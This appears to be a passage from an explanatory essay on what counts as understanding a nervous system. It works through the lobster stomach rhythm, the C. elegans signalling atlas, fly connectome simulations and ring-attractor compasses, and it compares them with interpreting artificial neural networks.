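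A person with the engineers' account of the 6502 can do well on all five tests. She can follow an instruction through the chip, predict what a broken carry will do and look up any module by name. She could also build a simple processor from gates, with some training, and count the steps a program takes. With only the results of the neuroscience methods, she could do little more than predict that damaging certain transistors will stop certain games.

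Somebody who wrongly believes that only A matters in the OR circuit would also do well on most of the tests. She can follow every step, look up what A does, build a circuit that gives the right output, and correctly deduce that the original is right every time. Only a prediction about a change can expose her mistake, and not every change will do so. Removing B leaves the output the same, which would seem to confirm her belief.

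She might well find the false explanation clearer than the true one, because it has fewer parts. Researchers therefore have to test whether an explanation is faithful separately from whether people can understand it. If their evidence fits both A and B, they should tell her so, even though she would probably find a definite answer more satisfying.

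## Animals whose wiring is mapped

Biologists now have complete wiring diagrams for a few animals, as Jonas and Kording had for their chip. Such a diagram, called a connectome, shows every neuron and every synapse, the contact where one neuron passes a signal to another. An engineer can use a chip's diagram to explain what the chip does. Whether anyone can do the same for an animal depends on what its diagram leaves out and how many neurons a behaviour involves.

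### The rhythm of a lobster's stomach

Lobsters and crabs chew their food in the stomach, and a cluster of about 30 neurons called the stomatogastric ganglion controls the movements. The cluster produces a slow rhythm for chewing and a faster one, the pyloric rhythm, for pumping and filtering the chewed food. According to *General Principles of Neuronal Co-transmission*, both rhythms continue much as before when researchers remove the stomach's nervous system and keep it in salt water. The timing must therefore come from the neurons themselves.

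Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, measured the pyloric rhythm in 99 lobsters. Here are two cycles with the average timing. Each character stands for a tenth of a second, and # means that the neurons are firing:

```
pacemaker   ######.........######.........
LP          ........####...........####...
PY          ##.........######.........####
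```

The pacemaker consists of one neuron called AB and two called PD, which fire together because electrical junctions link them. It produces bursts without any outside signal. While it fires, it inhibits the single LP neuron and the five to eight PY neurons, so they don't fire. When the inhibition ends, they rebound and fire bursts. LP rebounds first, because the pacemaker inhibits it mainly through a synapse whose effect fades quickly and inhibits PY mainly through a slower one. When the PY neurons start firing, they inhibit LP, which soon stops. Then the pacemaker fires again.

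Someone who understands this can predict that exchanging the fast and slow synapses will make PY fire before LP, and in simulations it does.

Finding the wiring was hard even here. Eve Marder (2015) recalls in *Understanding Brains* that in the early 1980s she and Judith Eisen realised "to our horror" that nine different circuits linking AB, PD and LP fitted all their recordings. They had to kill single neurons with light to find the right circuit. LP inhibits PD, and the effect spreads to AB through the electrical junctions, which had made LP seem to inhibit AB directly.

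### Twenty million versions

A person can know how the rhythm works without knowing how strong each synapse has to be. To find out, Prinz and colleagues simulated a simplified circuit with one model neuron for each of the three groups. They used five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, for 150 combinations. They also gave each of the seven synapses one of five or six strengths, from zero to strong enough to overwhelm the receiving neuron. This gave 135,000 sets of synapse strengths for each combination of neurons, or 20,250,000 circuits in all.

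About 20% of the circuits fired in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then applied a stricter standard, based on 15 measurements of the lobsters' rhythms, such as the length of each burst. Of all the circuits, 452,516 (2.2%) stayed within the lobsters' range on all 15. These included every combination of neurons, and six of the seven synapses took every strength from zero to the maximum. Only the synapse from LP to PY had to be weak, as it is in real lobsters. Two of the circuits produced nearly identical rhythms even though every setting shown for them differed at least threefold.

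No single list of settings can therefore explain the rhythm. The explanation in terms of a pacemaker and rebounding neurons still fits, but partly because Prinz and colleagues selected pacemaker models that burst on their own and LP and PY models that rebound. Their study shows that one mechanism can work with very different settings, but not that unrelated mechanisms can produce the same rhythm. Marder describes a stronger example, a model of five neurons in which three different mechanisms cause almost the same change in activity.

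Real animals may vary less than models, and Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, question whether a database of simulations can settle how nervous systems are built. But *Thermal acclimation and habitat-dependent differences in temperature robustness* cites two- to sixfold differences between living crabs in the ion channels of the same type of neuron, even though their rhythms are almost indistinguishable. The differences show when researchers change the temperature. In the cold, most of the rhythms slow down, then usually lose the LP neuron's activity, and stop when the PD neurons fail. In the heat, they break down in so many ways that no one description covers them.

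A person can understand from one explanation why every lobster's stomach neurons fire in the same order, but would have to measure a particular lobster to predict how its rhythm will fail. Similarly, Wu and colleagues' shuffle networks gave the same answers but did not all work in the same way.

### Signals outside the worm's wiring

In 1986 biologists published the connectome of *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. Researchers spent a decade on it, tracing neurons with felt-tip pens on printed microscope images (Kyllmann and Keesey, *Connectomes*, 2026).

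Backing up is one of the worm's best-explained behaviours. If something touches its head, touch-sensitive neurons excite a pair of neurons called AVD, which excite another pair, AVA. AVA drives the motor neurons that make the worm crawl backwards. A third pair, AVE, also excites AVA. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues stimulated an AVE neuron and saw AVA respond, as the wiring suggests. They also bred worms whose AVA neurons react to blue light, and these backed up more often than ordinary worms when the light was on. A recent simulation, *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, also includes the neurons for crawling forwards. Without a stimulus, these settle at a higher level of activity than the neurons for backing up, so the circuit favours forward movement.

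Randi and colleagues tested whether the wiring predicts signals equally well in the rest of the head. They used worms in which purple light can activate any neuron and active neurons glow more brightly. Every 30 seconds they aimed the light at one neuron and recorded the others. With 113 worms, they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of the possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of these pairs, stimulating the first neuron reliably changed the activity of the second.

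A direct connection between two neurons made a response more likely, but many directly connected pairs showed no response. Randi and colleagues also simulated how signals should spread along every path in the connectome, and these predictions agreed poorly with their measurements.

One reason is that a connectome doesn't show how strong a connection is, and doesn't always show whether it excites or inhibits. For example, the neuron AFD has the chemical machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY, but excites it with a different substance. This cannot be the only reason, because when Randi and colleagues chose the strength and sign of every known connection to best fit their measurements, the agreement improved but was still poor.

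Neurons also signal without synapses, by releasing small molecules called neuropeptides that drift through the surrounding fluid to any cell with a matching receptor. The neuron RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, yet stimulating it activated several neurons that, judging by the connectome, should not have responded. In mutant worms that release neuropeptides poorly, those responses were weak or absent. Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only this way, and there are probably more.

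The experiment had limits, since the worms' genetic changes left them crawling at a fifth of the normal speed or less, and the researchers held them still during the recordings. The simulation's assumptions about signal timing could also be wrong. But RID's effects are hard to explain from the connectome under any assumptions. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues, 2023) maps neuropeptide signalling separately, so someone who wants to understand the worm's mechanism now has to combine that map with the wiring diagram.

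### Running the fly's connectome

The connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, published in 2024, has about 139,000 neurons, 460 times as many as the worm has. Nobody could work out what the brain would do just by looking at such a diagram, so Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) simulated 127,400 of its neurons in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*.

Each simulated neuron rests at −52 millivolts and fires when it reaches −45. When a neuron fires, it raises or lowers the voltage of its targets in proportion to the number of synapses between them, and the effect soon fades. With these settings, one neuron needs about 160 synapses onto a resting neuron to make it fire with a single firing. The researchers set each neuron to excite or inhibit its targets based on the chemical it probably releases, which software predicted from microscope images. They adjusted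 only one number, the strength of a single synapse, and used the same value for every synapse.

Activating the simulated neurons that taste sugar also activated a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's proboscis, the tube it feeds through. When the connection strengths were shuffled, this happened in only one of 100 simulations. The model also unexpectedly predicted that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e, which researchers had thought attracted flies to weak salt, would suppress feeding, though not when the sugar was strong. Experiments on living flies confirmed both parts of this prediction.

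The simulation was sometimes right where a person guessing from the diagram would be wrong. Two groups of touch neurons in the antennae connect to the same grooming neuron, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. Only the first group activated the grooming neuron, both in the simulation and in recordings from flies, though a person would expect both groups to. The second group also excites three neurons that apparently inhibit the grooming neuron, and switching these off in the simulation removed the difference.

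Of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could test, 91% agreed with the experiments. Many were easy, because 106 of them concerned whether activating a particular type of neuron would extend the proboscis, and only 14 types did. Always answering no would have been right for 87% of these. The model was right for 95%, and it correctly identified 10 of the 14 types. It was right for 84% of the other predictions.

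The failures seem to come from what the model leaves out. In a real fly, activating a neuron called Phantom extends the proboscis, probably because Phantom inhibits Scapula, which otherwise inhibits the feeding neurons. In the simulation, every neuron is silent until something excites it, so inhibiting Scapula changes nothing. The model also missed the role of a neuron called Usnea, which seems to need neuropeptides, as RID does in the worm.

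### The brain joined to a body

Shiu and colleagues' simulation covered only the brain. Bates, Phelps and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, have since mapped a fly's brain together with its nerve cord, which controls the legs and wings. Their 155 proofreaders spent the equivalent of 38.6 years correcting errors in the software's tracing of the neurons. The map suggests that the strongest influences on a motor neuron come mostly from sense organs in the same part of the body. Longer connections coordinate these local loops, and the regions for learning and navigation supervise them. If so, a reader can study the control of one leg partly on its own, much as Simon hoped for nearly decomposable systems.

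Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, ran this map in a simulated body, using Shiu and colleagues' settings and no training. The simulated fly walked around obstacles and reached 95% of the sources of a smell. After the researchers shuffled which neurons connect to which, the fly reached only 18%. The wiring evidently matters a great deal, but the fly's movement also depended on a rule the researchers wrote to turn the motor neurons' activity into steps. Under this rule, more activity on one side turns the simulated fly away from that side, whereas the neurons involved turn a real fly towards it.

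They also tested 15 pathways whose function was already known, and seven passed. A pathway generally carried a signal if it supplied at least 2% of its target's input, a rule that a reader could apply with the diagram and a calculator. In one pathway that failed, the neuron that makes a fly jump away from danger connects to a jumping muscle's motor neuron mainly through an electrical junction, which the map doesn't include. The pathway worked once the researchers added the junction. In the model, a smell activated 68% of the neurons in a region for learning, compared with 5% to 10% in a real fly. To get a realistic level, they had to weaken one class of synapses to about a seventh of its original strength.

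Biologists have used other simulations to find neurons worth studying. Kyllmann and Keesey report that one model of the nerve cord identified a circuit of three neurons that could produce the rhythm of walking. The same model predicted that activating DNb08, a neuron nobody had tested, would also cause rhythmic leg movements, and experiments in flies confirmed this.

### A compass that fits on a page

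A fly uses a ring of neurons in the middle of its brain to keep track of which way it is facing. Neighbouring neurons stand for neighbouring directions, and only one stretch of the ring is active at any moment. *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables* describes how this bump of activity moves round the ring when the fly turns and stays in place when the fly stops, even in the dark.

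An invented ring of eight neurons, numbered so that 8 is next to 1, shows how this can work. At each step, a neuron keeps its old activity, adds what it receives from its neighbours, and subtracts a quarter of the ring's total activity. Negative results become zero. While the fly keeps facing one way, each neuron passes half its activity to each neighbour. While the fly turns right, each neuron passes all its activity to the neighbour on the right.

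```
position                  1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8
start                     0  1  2  1  0  0  0  0
after a step facing ahead 0  1  2  1  0  0  0  0
after a step turning      0  0  2  2  0  0  0  0
after another             0  0  1  3  1  0  0  0
```

Excitation from neighbours sustains the bump, and the shared inhibition stops it from spreading. Turning makes the excitation lopsided, which moves the bump from position 3 to position 4. In the fly, one group of neurons shifts the bump during left turns and another during right turns. Errors would build up if the fly relied on turning alone, so it also uses visible landmarks to correct the bump's position.

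Theorists had proposed such rings decades before anyone found one in a fly, so biologists knew what to look for. *Ring Attractor Dynamics Emerge from a Spiking Model* (Kakaria and de Bivort, 2017) lists other behaviour that the theory accounts for. When two landmarks compete, for example, the bump settles on one instead of stopping halfway between them.

Pisokas, Heinze and Webb (2020), in *The head direction circuit of two insect species*, simulated the compasses of flies and locusts and found that both can work as rings. Because their wiring differs, the fly's compass responds faster to turns and the locust's is less affected by noise. A reader who knows only the ring principle can explain how both insects hold a direction, but not why the fly's compass is faster.

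### When nothing is hidden

Almost everything missing from a connectome is available for an artificial network. Each weight has a known sign and strength, no signal travels outside the connections, and researchers can repeat any run exactly. Artificial networks are still hard to explain, so missing measurements are not the whole problem. ARC has all this information about its network of 16 units but cannot deduce the network's accuracy. Biologists with perfect measurements of the worm would be in much the same position, with 302 neurons to explain.

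The stomach rhythm and the compass are better explained than ARC's network, although nobody has measured every connection in either. Both do a job that people could describe before they understood the neurons, and the neurons have fairly separate roles. It also helps that biologists can find the same neurons in different animals. Every lobster has an LP neuron and every worm has AVA, so what one laboratory learns about them remains useful to others for decades. Everyone can study an exact copy of an artificial network, but training a new model produces new neurons, which someone has to match with the old ones or study from scratch.

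Access also makes it easy to mistake a working copy for an explanation. *FPGAFly* (2026) describes how to run a connectome of 166,700 fly neurons on a single chip. Marder warned that models that try to copy the brain in full detail "will be as difficult to understand as the brain itself", and will also be wrong, since each added detail brings new approximations. A copy of a language model's weights is exact, so it adds no approximations, but it is still as hard to understand as the original.

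From existing explanations, a person can follow the lobster's rhythm or the ring of eight neurons step by step, and could write a simple simulation of either. She can predict the effect of stimulating AVA in a worm, but not of stimulating most other neurons. She couldn't build a fly's brain from what she knows, and Shiu and colleagues doubt that even their simulation gets the firing rates right. She can look up nearly any neuron in the fly and find its type, its partners and the chemical it probably releases, but often not what it is for. The dictionary for Qwen3-32B instead leaves out the partners.
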